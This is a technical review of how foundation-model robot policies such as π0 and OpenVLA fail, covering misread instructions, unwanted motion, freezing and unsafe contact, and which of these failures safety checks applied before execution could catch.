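# Failure modes of foundation-model robot control, and which of them a check before execution could catch

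## How a learned policy moves a robot, and where a command can be checked

For most of their history, industrial robots repeated motions that an engineer had programmed in advance, in work cells where every part was placed where the program required it. Over the past few years, laboratories and companies have begun to replace these programs with foundation models, which are very large neural networks that developers first train on broad data, mostly images and text from the web, and then adapt to a particular job. In a robot, the adapted network serves as a policy, a learned program that takes what the robot senses and returns the next motion. Much current work uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output robot actions. Robots with such policies can fold laundry, clear tables and make espresso, but they also make mistakes,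 which they carry out as physical movements.

A pre-execution check is a program that can run between the model's output and the motors. It inspects a proposed plan or action and can pass, alter or block it before the robot moves. Whether a check could catch a given error depends on where the error arises and what information is available at that point.

### From the sentence to the cup

Suppose a person tells a two-armed robot to put the cup in the box. A speech recogniser turns the sentence into text, and problems can already arise at this stage. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) mentions recognition results that drop out, stray sentences from a nearby conversation, and requests for an object that is not present.

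Some policies turn the text directly into motion, while others plan first. *π0.5* (2025), a VLA from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, outputs the next step in words, such as "pick up the cup", and then generates the motion for that step. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a later model from the same company in which a person can also supply the steps, and an image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. A plan can rest on a false assumption about the scene. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household planner that assumes a drawer is open; here, the planner might treat a closed box as open.

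The policy next receives the camera images. π0.7 takes up to four views, each shrunk to 448 by 448 pixels, along with the robot's joint angles. Problems arise when the scene is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the developers used to train the policy. Kim and colleagues list weak spatial grounding among the faults in that situation, and it could cause the policy to misjudge the cup's position by a few centimetres.

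The policy uses these inputs to compute an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions for the robot to execute. A π0.5 chunk has 50 steps and covers one second. π0.7 also produces 50 steps, but the robot executes only 15 or 25 before switching to a new chunk, so at 50 commands a second, each observation of the scene determines 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of motion. A chunk can contain a hallucinated action, a motion suited to an object, place or instruction absent from the current scene. For example, the arm might reach smoothly for the spot where cups stood in the training recordings.

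The chunk then has to travel to the robot, sometimes from a separate computer, and it can arrive after the cup has moved. (Ai and colleagues prepare π0.7 for this by simulating delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training.)

A low-level controller, which is fast conventional software, turns each action into joint movements or motor currents. If the action gives a target for the gripper, a routine called inverse kinematics first calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there. π0.7's robots use a simple proportional-derivative controller, which pushes each joint toward its target in proportion to the remaining distance and damps the movement. This control loop has no representation of objects such as cups or tables, so if the target is two centimetres below the tabletop, the robot will press on the tabletop.

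Finally, the fingers close. The cup's weight, friction and stiffness begin to matter only at this point, so a paper cup may crumple or a wet one may slip even if the command was reasonable.

Small error rates compound over a long task. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, calculates that a policy with 99% reliability at each step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. A robot that can detect an error and try again would do better, but in many of the cases that matter, it does not detect the error.

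### What training teaches, and what it leaves out

Developers teach a VLA mainly by demonstration. A person performs the task with the robot, usually by teleoperation (control from a distance), while the system records images, joint angles and commands. Training then adjusts the network so that the recorded actions become more probable given the recorded inputs. In symbols, it maximises the average of log π(a | o, C), where a is the next chunk of actions, o the recent observations and C the instruction with any other context. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained the first model of the π series on over 10,000 hours of robot data, then on 5 to more than 100 hours of carefully chosen demonstrations for a particular task. They deliberately kept rougher material in the first stage because clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, and so few examples of recovering from one.

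The network also needs a way to express a motion, and one option is to treat the motion like text. According to *FAST* (2025), the usual scheme divides the range of each action dimension into 256 equal bins, and the language model predicts bin numbers, or tokens, as it would predict words. If a dimension spans half a metre, each bin covers about two millimetres. This scheme produces many tokens (350 for 50 steps of an arm with seven action dimensions), and at high command rates neighbouring tokens are so alike that the predictions get worse. *FAST* compresses the chunk before turning it into tokens, using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress photographs.

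The alternative generates continuous motion, by diffusion or by a variant of it called flow matching. In flow matching, training takes a recorded chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε and blends them:

x = (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network receives the blend x and learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To produce a motion, the computer starts from fresh noise and moves it along the predicted direction in ten steps in π0, five in π0.7 and four in *ScaleVLA* (2026). Diffusion also removes noise in steps, but according to *X-DiffVLA* (2026), flow matching needs fewer.

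Diffusion and flow matching are less direct than plain regression, which outputs the numbers in one step and which *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) lists as another option in current use. But they can represent several ways of doing a task and pick one. If half the demonstrators carried the cup to the left of a bottle and half to the right, a regression network that predicts the average would carry it into the bottle. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) reports that the field has largely moved from tokens to continuous outputs, partly for this reason. However, *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a version of π0 with compressed tokens matched the flow-matching original with less training compute. Because diffusion and flow matching start from random noise, the same cup, box and sentence can yield different chunks on different runs, so each new chunk has to be checked,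 even if the last one passed.

This procedure does not mark any action as forbidden. It only gives a low probability to actions that never occur in the recordings. Pouring water over a laptop and waving at an empty wall are both missing from the data for different reasons, but the data do not record those reasons. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) formally states that imitation reproduces the behaviour in the dataset and does not explicitly enforce safety when the robot runs. Kim and colleagues add that real datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures.

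Demonstrations do not even teach a policy to stand still, because each one starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. Some developers also remove the moments in which the robot does not move. In a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, Jang and colleagues gave six trained policies an empty instruction, from 200 starting arrangements each. All six started moving every time, and five of them completed a task that nobody had requested in 30.5 to 94.0% of episodes. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of the six. With two policies, sentences that named a real object and an impossible action still led to an unrequested task in 61 to 73% of episodes. Retraining with examples of holding still helped in part. The policy no longer completed tasks on empty or meaningless input, but it kept the arm in place reliably in only one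 of three training runs, and it still started on instructions it could not carry out.

All six policies were tuned on one family of simulated tasks in which every episode calls for action, so the fact that they started every time may overstate how readily a more broadly trained policy would start. The gap in the training recipe is general, though.

### Failing and endangering

Task failures and unsafe actions can each occur without the other. In a task failure, the robot does not achieve what the person asked. An unsafe action is a motion that could injure a person or damage property.

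A robot can complete its task unsafely, for example by slamming a bottle onto a shelf or by sweeping a salt shaker off the counter while fetching a cup. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulation by adding safety rules to existing tests. Fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of tabletop tasks still broke a rule in 18 to 28% of episodes. In simulated kitchens, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke one. The rules include contact forces above 200 newtons, which is a serious knock, but also moving an uninvolved object by more than five millimetres. The percentages count minor and serious violations equally, so the benchmark also has a separate severity score. None of the scenes included people.

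In the opposite case, the motion is harmless but fails the task. For example, the gripper closes beside the cup and the arm returns to rest without it. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, reports a similar problem in a simulated two-armed robot, which failed to transfer a cube in 19 of 50 episodes. Gupta attributes the failures to motions that looked physically valid but did not accomplish the task. A check built to prevent injury is not meant to stop such motions, so allowing them should not count as a failure of the check.

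Developers now train policies on failures, but mostly on task errors rather than dangerous behavior. Ai and colleagues label recordings with a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of whether the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp or doing the wrong subtask, then ask π0.7 at run time for quality 5 and no mistakes. They have no label for danger. Training on safety itself helps somewhat. Using their own safety labels, Fan and colleagues raised π0.5's share of safe episodes on one simulated suite from 85.0 to 90.8%. *VLSA* (2025) objects that safety learned through penalties remains a soft objective, which the policy trades against others, and not a hard constraint. The 9.2% of episodes that were still unsafe support this objection.

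### Four kinds of check before the robot moves

Kim and colleagues distinguish a guard that screens plans (a "decision gate") from one that screens motor commands (an "action gate"). If a policy writes out its next step, as π0.5 does, the decision gate can check that step, but if the policy goes straight from pixels to motion, the gate can check only the instruction and the camera image.

The simplest check sets limits on position and speed. In Gupta's version, software clips each joint command to an allowed range, caps the change from one step to the next, and clips again because the cap can push a command back out of range. Cheap as this is, it is often absent from research code. Gupta reports that the deployment script of OpenVLA, a well-known open model, sends raw outputs to the motors with no bounds check, and that π0 streams its actions over a network connection without validation.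 (Many commercial arms enforce limits of their own further down.)

A collision filter estimates where obstacles are and changes any command that would bring the arm too close to them. The safety layer in *VLSA* does this with control barrier functions, which are mathematical rules for keeping a system inside a safe region. Anomaly detection compares the current images, the policy's internal signals or its commands with those from training or from successful runs, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Many failure detectors, which estimate during a task whether the policy is failing or about to fail, work this way.

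A check of meaning uses a second model, usually one that reads both images and text, to judge whether the instruction or plan makes sense in the scene. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists problems such a check should look for, including a missing object, several objects that fit the description, an ability the robot lacks, and an instruction that contradicts itself. Hand-written rules are a possible alternative, but *HomeGuard* (2026) argues that they fail in cluttered rooms because nobody can list every combination of objects in advance.

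| Check | Information at the moment of decision | An error it would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Position and speed limits | Commanded positions and speeds, current joint angles | A slow, legal reach for the wrong cup |
| Collision filter | Estimated shapes and distances of nearby objects | Placing a full cup on top of someone's papers |
| Anomaly detection | Degree of difference from earlier data | A harmful motion that resembles the training data |
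| Check of meaning | Instruction, camera image, and the plan if there is one | A sensible plan that the arm executes three centimetres off |

Installing all four checks is not enough to close the gaps. Kim and colleagues point out that a physical filter cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous, while a model that reasons about meaning is too slow to prevent a collision. A meaning check may also share training data with the policy it guards, in which case both can be wrong in the same situations.

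Blocking a command can itself be dangerous. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the arm with the pan in mid-air. Stopping helps only when it leads to a safe state, a condition in which the robot can remain without causing harm. With a hot pan in the gripper, the better command is probably to slow down and set the pan somewhere farther away.

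Emergency stops and force sensing are an older layer of protection that acts once motion has begun. An emergency stop removes power or applies brakes when a person or a circuit triggers it. Force sensing halts or softens the motion when the load on a joint or gripper passes a threshold. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety across the whole robot, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the physical layer the last line of defence. They note that the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate from a collaborative robot. The advantage of these devices over every check in the table is that they respond to what is happening at the point of contact. They can keep a blow from becoming a crushing injury, but they cannot undo an action the robot has already completed, such as removing the salt shaker from the counter.

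### What the evidence can support

Most of the numbers on VLA failures come from simulation, which lets researchers control the conditions of a test. Jang and colleagues, for example, could change only the instruction while holding the scene and the random seed fixed, which no physical laboratory can do exactly. But a simulated result carries over to a real robot only to the extent that someone has matched the simulator to that robot. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* cites a simulator that tracked real performance well on the two robot set-ups it was built around but failed to predict the performance of recent general-purpose VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, criticizes the dominance of simulation in safety research at the expense of physical validation.

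Laboratory trials include real friction, cameras and delay, but many studies run only 10 to 20 trials per task. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate of nearly 14%. Only 16.7% of the papers in the 582-paper survey give confidence intervals or a comparable measure of uncertainty. Most such trials also wouldn't show whether a success was safe, since 57.9% of the papers report success rate as their only main metric.

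Company reports are good evidence of how a system works but weaker evidence of how often it fails, because the company chooses which runs to count and seldom publishes the number of attempts or human interventions. Physical Intelligence does acknowledge that π0.5 often makes mistakes, both in working out what a task requires and in its motor commands, but does not say how many of them were dangerous.

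Press reports and bystander video can establish that a robot fell or struck someone on a certain day. They rarely reveal the command behind the motion, or even whether a learned policy, a scripted routine or a remote operator was in control. Court filings can reveal more, since a lawsuit may bring out internal test results and messages that a company would not publish. But a complaint is one party's account, and a force measurement in it remains an allegation until the other side has answered and a court has weighed the evidence.

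## Misread instructions and misplaced motions: a general-purpose policy in an unfamiliar kitchen

In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab ran more than 300 trials of a public version of Physical Intelligence's π0 on a robot arm in their own test kitchen. They were largely impressed, because until then nobody could download someone else's controller, load it onto their own robot and expect even simple things to work. Their report, *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, also records the failures and suggests a cause for most of them.

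The lab calls its method a "vibe check". The researchers made up tasks as they went along, moved the cameras, rearranged objects and looked for edge cases. The resulting rates describe how π0 performed in these improvised tests, so they aren't estimates of how often it would fail in a household.

The model was π0-FAST-DROID, which outputs the compressed action tokens of *FAST*. Its developers had fine-tuned it on DROID, a large public dataset of robot manipulation. The arm was a seven-joint Franka with a two-finger gripper, the same kind of robot as in DROID. The policy received an instruction and two colour images, one from beside the table and one from the wrist, each shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Nobody calibrated the cameras or tuned anything for the room.

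On average, the robot got 42.3% of the way through a task. Its rate of complete success was 24% for picking up and placing objects, 28.5% for drawers, doors and lids, and 19.4% for folding fabric. With coffee machines, it made 8% progress. The lab prints the same pair of figures for its household-object tests and its human-interaction tests, which looks like a copying error. The robot could still pick up a transparent bottle and find a yellow toy fish on top of a colourful board game, so poor vision alone does not explain the failures.

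### The effect of wording

When told to "close the toilet", the robot arm wandered about and never closed the kitchen's toy toilet, but it succeeded every time when told to "close the white lid of the toilet". The lab reports these results as 0% and 100% without giving the number of trials. Similarly, the robot placed a food can correctly in 58.3% of trials when told to place it "into the red tray" and in none when told "into the tray". The lab also varied the trays, so wording may not account for all of the difference.

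GRASP Lab attributes the problem to the language side of the policy. π0 is built on PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, which is small compared with commercial chatbots and has less common sense to apply to out-of-distribution instructions. This explanation is plausible, but the toilet example doesn't isolate it, because the longer instruction names a colour and a part, which also indicate where in the image to look and what to move. A test that added only one of these details would better isolate the cause.

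When the researchers typed a long string of random letters, the arm picked up a marker pen, and it did so every time. The lab points out that marker pens make up 16.67% of the objects in DROID. The training objective from the previous section suggests how this could happen. If the instruction C carries no information, the best the network can do is roughly an average over the instructions that came with similar images in training:

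p(a | o) = Σ p(C | o) π(a | o, C), summed over all instructions C.

In a scene with a pen on the table, many of those instructions would have been about the pen. The same mechanism would explain why the simulated policies of Jang and colleagues moved when given an empty instruction. But it can't be the full explanation, because the input "xxx" repeatedly made the arm reach for blocks. Unless the pens had been cleared away for that trial, the meaningless text still had some influence on the arm's choice.

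### Freezing

When asked to open a drawer, the arm took hold of the handle and stopped. On other occasions it froze in mid-air while handing a toy pineapple to a person. The task then stayed unfinished until someone intervened.

The drawer failure stems from both the training recordings and π0's lack of memory. According to the lab, most training images of a hand on a handle come from moments when nothing moves, so the most probable action for that image is to stay put. π0 selects its actions from the current images alone, so if it stays put, the next image is nearly identical and leads to nearly the same decision.

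Staff at Physical Intelligence suggested adding some randomness, so that the policy samples among likely actions instead of always taking the most likely one. If staying put has a probability of 0.9 at each decision, a policy that always takes the most likely action will stay stuck indefinitely, while one that samples has about a 12% chance of still being stuck after 20 decisions (0.9²⁰, if the draws are independent). The lab does not report a before-and-after comparison, and randomness can also produce an unlikely action when the likely one was right.

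*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026), from Imperial College London, offers some independent support for the idea that idle frames in the training data teach a policy to stay still. The team trained five policies on recordings made with a small arm, the SO-101. In preliminary runs, policies that predict short action chunks sometimes never left the starting position. For two of the policies, the team cut the motionless frames from the beginning of the recordings. A third, a fully fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, was trained with those frames and often stood still unless someone raised the arm slightly before the run, by about eight millimetres on a later estimate. π0.5 and another policy were also trained with the motionless frames and didn't need this help, but they predict 50 and 30 steps at a time, far enough ahead to reach past a short pause. These were practical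 fixes rather than a controlled experiment.

The robot also pauses occasionally because the policy's tokens fail to decode correctly. They should form rows of eight numbers, which matches seven joints and a gripper, but one error message reports an array of 79 numbers, which can't be split evenly into rows of eight. When decoding fails, the code substitutes "no motion" and queries the policy again, usually getting a valid result.

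Covering the cameras also caused failures. With the wrist camera covered, the robot froze in all four trials of a simple pick-and-place task. With the side camera covered partway through, it succeeded in two of four. An arm that has stopped is not necessarily in a safe state. GRASP Lab warns users not to shut down the policy's server when the arm stops early, because the robot may continue moving before the server restarts.

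### Heights and hands

π0 correctly interpreted the instruction "Place the plastic bottle into the pink bowl". It picked up the bottle and carried it toward the bowl, but hit the side every time because it didn't lift the bottle high enough to clear the rim. Telling it to raise the bottle, or to raise it by ten centimetres, did not help. The lab's explanation is that the policy can't accurately measure distance from its images, and it suggests adding a depth camera or a map of the occupied space. In a similar failure, involving a cup under a coffee machine, the arm ran into the top of the machine.

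The most serious failure involved people. When asked to touch the index finger of an outstretched hand, the robot found the finger but applied the gripper's strong force. The lab adds that the arm sometimes accidentally hits or grasps a user's hand, which could injure the user. It reports no injuries and does not say how often this happens. The causes it names are poor distance estimates, no sense of touch, and no safety constraints anywhere in the system.

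The same researchers praise π0 for staying on task while people moved around in the side camera's view, which they attribute partly to its relying on the wrist camera when it picks things up. This helps the robot complete its task but is less reassuring for safety, because a policy whose motion does not change when a person walks into view has shown no sign of making room for that person.

### Acting without a valid target

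In an informal trial, it is hard to tell a misread instruction from a clumsy motion. Tien-Smith and colleagues designed *Spa-Bench* to separate the two on a real robot. They recorded 1,200 demonstrations of six tabletop tasks. Four require choosing an object by its state (open, closed, upright or upside-down), its relative size, its relation to another object or its place in a row. The other two require placing one object on a given side of another and leaving a certain number of objects in a bowl.

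The test deliberately varies which words go with which object, though the objects' positions also change between scenes. The policies learned "upside-down" from a striped cup. They also learned to move an upside-down white cup, but the instruction said only to move a white cup into the bowl. They never saw a demonstration labelled "upside-down white cup". In the test, the robot has to take an upside-down white cup that stands beside an upright one. Since the word, the cup and the motion are all familiar, a failure suggests that the policy has trouble combining them.

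For 20 scenes per task, the team repeated the test with an instruction that named the target directly, such as "move the crushed Coke can into the bowl", instead of describing where the can stood. Three policies each completed the full set of 900 runs: π0.5; MolmoAct2, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI; and a version of GR00T-N1.7 whose language model stayed frozen during fine-tuning.

| Policy | Familiar pairings (120 runs) | New pairings (300 runs) | New pairings, matched scenes (120 runs) | Same scenes, target named (120 runs) |
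|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 60.8% | 89.2% |
| π0.5 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 45.0% | 83.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7, frozen language model | 67.5% | 44.3% | 41.7% | 81.7% |

The scene and the required motion are the same in the last two columns, yet success roughly doubles for two of the policies when the instruction names the object. Two other policies did too badly on familiar pairings to be worth testing further. The fully fine-tuned GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 25 of 120 runs, and VLA-0, which writes its actions as plain-text numbers, succeeded in none of 72.

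Rewording the instructions lowered success on the spatial descriptions by 7 to 15 percentage points for all three policies. On direct instructions, it made no difference for π0.5 and MolmoAct2 but lowered GR00T-N1.7's success by about 12 points. These newer policies are therefore still sensitive to wording, as π0 was, though much less so on these tests than the toilet example would suggest.

The clearest evidence of hallucinated actions comes from scenes in which nothing matched the instruction. The robot might be told to take an object from a position that didn't exist in the row, or a cup in a state that none of the cups was in. It should have stayed still, but did so in only 3 of 180 runs across three tasks and three policies. No demonstration had included a request the robot shouldn't act on, so the result reflects the policies' default behavior. GR00T-N1.7 was trained with idle frames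 removed, but that can't be the main reason for the movement, because π0.5 and MolmoAct2 trained on the full recordings and moved almost as reliably.

A robot that stays still has not necessarily understood the instruction either. When the bowl already held the requested number of objects, the policies correctly did nothing in 80 to 85% of runs. But they also failed all 150 runs with new counting combinations, 148 of them by doing nothing when they should have acted. In the placement task, the robot left the pen in place in 75 to 95% of runs when it was already on the requested side of the block, but corrected it in only 5 to 15% of runs when it was on the wrong side. These policies would have scored well on a benchmark that included only scenes where inaction was right.

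The evaluators sorted each failed run into one of nine modes:

- no action at all
- the wrong object
- the right kind of object but the wrong one of its kind
- a failed grasp
- the right object with the wrong final position, direction or count
- a drop or an early release
- a failure to let go
- drift away from the intended path
- running out of time

When several problems occurred together, only the one judged most responsible was recorded, so the counts depend on judgement, but the patterns are strong. For cup and container states, 75 of 77 failures involved the wrong one of two similar objects. For places in a row, 74 of 79 involved a wrong object. In 32 of their 39 failures on the placement task, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 approached the right object but then produced the wrong arrangement.

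All of these results come from one small arm in one room, with at most five candidate objects, and each policy had been adapted to that arm. They don't measure how well π0.5 would work on the robots it was developed for.

### Memorised motion in simulation

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, divided into four suites. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% on it largely to rote memorisation of fixed mappings from the training set. When each test scene closely resembles a training scene, a policy can score this well by repeating a motion from training, which will end in the right place even if the policy ignores the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* varies the objects, their initial states, the instructions and the surroundings. If the bowl is moved and the arm still goes to its old position, the policy has memorised a path.

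*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) applies seven kinds of change separately, in a test set of 10,030 variants. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official rules allow a policy to train only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. Layout variants add distracting objects or move the target. Language variants rephrase the instruction without changing its meaning; *Libra-VLA* (2026) gives the example of replacing "pick up" with "grasp". The table shows success rates for OpenVLA and for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version with a different fine-tuning recipe.

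| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Starting pose of the robot | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All variants | 15.6% | 69.6% |

The 79.5% doesn't show that OpenVLA-OFT handles language well, because a policy can ignore the instruction and still succeed when it is reworded with the same meaning. The results by suite suggest that OpenVLA-OFT partly does this. In LIBERO-Goal, the scene stays the same and only the goal differs, so the policy can't determine the task from the images alone, and rewording cuts its success to 53.2%. In LIBERO-Object, where the scene reveals more about the task, it scores 99.0% on reworded instructions. To tell whether a policy uses its inputs or relies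 on memory, a test has to change what the instruction asks for while keeping the scene the same, or keep the instruction and move the object.

Newer policies do better overall. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 84.6% overall on *LIBERO-Plus*, against 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT in its comparison. The paper's own policy passes the instruction through a separate planner, which keeps differences in wording from reaching the part that generates motion. That policy has the highest score under image noise, 88.1%, but scores only 9.8% when the camera moves, so robustness to one kind of change evidently doesn't carry over to the others.

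### A larger comparison, and what newer models improve

The Penn trials involved one laboratory and one policy. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven policies at seven universities, all on Franka arms with the same DROID equipment. Evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and scored both. They then ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 episodes over 612 tasks.

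π0-FAST-DROID came out strongest of the seven, so the Pennsylvania failures belong to the best policy in the pool and not to a weak one. Across all seven, the evaluators found that moving and placing single objects worked most reliably. Tool use, cloth and detailed instructions caused more trouble, often ending in partial motion or a frozen arm. Policies that generate actions as compressed tokens followed instructions more precisely than those using flow matching, although the latter did well in fluid movements such as wiping.

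*RoboArena* includes a longer report on π0-FAST-DROID, which lists freezing after a first failed attempt, hovering with an object still in the gripper, and collisions with cabinets and shelves. It also mentions that the arm moved when an evaluator had told it to "do absolutely nothing". The report gives a more favorable account of typos than the Penn study does, with the policy treating "non-read" as "non-red" and complying. A language model wrote this report from the evaluators' notes. Atreya and colleagues checked its comparisons between policies against the win rates, and most held up, but the report doesn't give frequencies for the failure modes it lists. *RoboArena* shows that the failures occur in other rooms with other evaluators, but it is not a fully independent replication, because Penn was one of its seven sites and several of the same people worked on both studies.

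Physical Intelligence has since worked on several of these weaknesses. π0.7 can take up to six past frames per camera, one second apart, whereas π0 used only the current frame. In principle, this lets the policy detect that it has been holding a handle for several seconds. Ai and colleagues report good results on tasks that need memory, such as keeping track of swapped mugs, but they don't report how often the policy freezes.

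The instruction-following tests used four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data, with 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. π0.7 followed clearly more instructions than π0.5 or π0.6. All three models handled ordinary descriptions, but π0.7 did better with unusual ones such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup".

In their most relevant experiment, the researchers told the robot to do the reverse of what its training data showed, putting dishes in the trash and rubbish in the dish bin. Earlier models struggled, and π0.7 followed the instruction much better. Another task was to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings showed only the opposite. For this, π0.7 needed help from a second model that generates a picture of the desired result. A policy that can act against the most common pattern in its data should be less prone to reach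 for a pen without good reason, but the company doesn't report testing π0.7 with nonsense text or a request with no valid target. These results also come from the developer's own evaluations. *Spa-Bench*, an outside evaluation, reports less favourable results for π0.5, and none of these studies includes a comparable outside test of π0.7.

### What a success rate can establish

Some researchers drew a more general conclusion in 2026. Developers often take rising benchmark scores as evidence that knowledge from web images and text carries over to physical action. The critics reply that a success rate cannot support this, because success requires two separate abilities. The policy has to work out which object and which result the instruction refers to, and then it has to produce a motion that achieves the result. If m is the probability of the right interpretation and d the probability of a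 right motion given that interpretation, the success rate is

s = m × d.

A score of 45% could come from a policy that interprets half of its instructions correctly and moves well 90% of the time, or from one with those two rates swapped. Even a high score doesn't show that either ability extends to new situations if the test overlaps with the training data, because the overlap inflates both rates. The critics add that with each new system, the optimistic interpretation of its predecessors' scores tends to be repeated and stated more strongly.

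The argument's arithmetic seems right to me for ordinary benchmark scores, but it would be too strong to claim that the two abilities can't be told apart.

*Spa-Bench* separates misread instructions from misplaced motions. If naming the target makes a correct interpretation nearly certain, π0.5's 83.3% success rate on direct instructions is an estimate of d, the probability that it completes the task once it has understood the instruction. Its success rate on the same scenes with spatial wording is 45.0%. Dividing this by 83.3% implies that m, the probability that it understands the spatial instruction, is about 0.54. The same calculation gives 0.68 for MolmoAct2 and 0.51 for GR00T-N1.7. These estimates are rough because a change of wording can also change the arm's path.

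That experiment keeps the motions familiar, so it is weak evidence of whether d would survive an unfamiliar one. *LIBERO-Plus* tests this more directly by changing only the robot's starting pose. The instruction and objects stay the same, but OpenVLA-OFT's success rate still falls to 31.9%. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also separates reasoning from the limits of motor control. It finds that policies persist with familiar behaviour after the situation has changed and lose track of what has already happened. It concludes that static tests hide these faults by rewarding memorised trajectories. Controlled tests can therefore measure both abilities, and have so far found weaknesses in both.

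### Which of these errors a check could stop

The failures in this section differ in what a pre-execution check would need to have in front of it.

| Failure | Information needed to stop it | Available before the motion? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed action tokens | The length of the output | Yes, and existing code uses it |
| Nonsense text, or no valid target | Instruction and camera image | Yes |
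| Bottle too low to clear the bowl | Depth, and the size of the held object | Yes, with a depth sensor |
| Gripper closing on a hand | Position of the hand, and a limit on grip force | Partly |
| Wrong cup, or wrong side of the block | Instruction, image, and where the motion is heading | Often only partway through |
| Legitimate but unfamiliar wording | How this particular policy responds to the phrase | Rarely |
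| Freezing | How long the robot has made no progress | No, only during the task |

Nonsense text is the easiest of the untreated cases to catch, since a program can reject a string of random letters without looking at the scene. A missing object is harder because a second model has to compare the instruction with the image, and it may make its own mistakes about which cup is upside-down. But all the information that model needs is available before the arm moves, and the 177 unwanted motions in *Spa-Bench* show how much such a check would have to catch.

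The Pennsylvania laboratory already owned hardware suitable for checking whether the bottle would hit the bowl. Its stereo cameras can measure depth, but the policy used only their colour images. A collision filter could use the depth measurements for this check, provided that it treated the bottle as part of the arm.

The hand squeeze is a harder case because the instruction required contact. A filter that kept the gripper away from people would have prevented the squeeze, but it would also have blocked the task. The gripper's force was adjustable, so a low limit set in advance would have reduced the danger without any knowledge of the scene, but no check before contact could show whether the remaining force was harmless.

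A motion to the wrong place can satisfy every speed and position limit. If two white cups are next to each other, a reach for the wrong one can be as free of collisions as a reach for the right one, and a check of the instruction's meaning would pass it because the instruction is sensible. To catch the error, a check would have to infer the target from the commands. That is difficult when the policy replans every half second, because the check sees only a short piece of the path at a time, and early in the reach both cups may still be possible targets. Even a written next step such as "pick up the white cup" would not identify which cup the robot is reaching for.

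The request "close the toilet" has nothing wrong with it, so blocking it would only replace one task failure with another. A check that can alter its input might rewrite the request in the verb-and-object form that GRASP Lab recommends, but the instruction that failed here already had that form.

When a robot freezes, a check before execution has nothing to block, because a command to stay still is within every limit and causes no collision. In *Spa-Bench*, the 148 counting runs in which the robot took no action make up 30% of all failures on new pairings, and no filter on outgoing commands would have made any of them succeed. A failure detector could notice the lack of progress and call for help, but only after some seconds, during which the arm may be holding a cup of water over the table.

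## Failed grasps that go unnoticed: 320 trials on a low-cost arm

A robot arm without a sense of touch can miss a pen, fail to detect the miss, and carry on with the task, moving its empty gripper to where the pen was supposed to go. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports this and other failures in 320 trials on a real arm.

The SO-101, which Tien-Smith and colleagues also used, is a 3D-printed arm with six small servo motors. Hickok (2026) puts the cost of its parts at about $120 to $150 in *SO-101 Bench*. Its gears have play, its movements jitter, and it does not return to exactly the same position twice. Yu and Qiu of Hiroshima University see this imprecision as an advantage because a cheap arm exposes faults that precise laboratory hardware can hide.

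### Four policies on four tasks

Yu and Qiu compared three VLAs with ACT, an older kind of policy that learns a single task from demonstrations, without any pretraining on images and text. The VLAs were π0.5, Wall-X from X Square Robot, and SmolVLA, a compact model with 450 million parameters. For each task, Yu and Qiu trained every policy on the same 100 teleoperated demonstrations and then ran it 20 times.

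| Policy | Move a pen from left to right | Sort blocks by colour | Pack snacks into a box | Put a pen in a holder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 56.25% |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 51.25% |
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 33.75% |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 32.5% |

Each policy attempted each task 20 times, so one trial changes a task's success rate by five percentage points, and small differences between policies mean little. Over 80 trials each, ACT had one more success than SmolVLA, and π0.5 had four more than Wall-X. The differences between tasks are much larger. Every policy moved the pen in at least 14 of 20 trials, but none sorted the blocks in more than 2.

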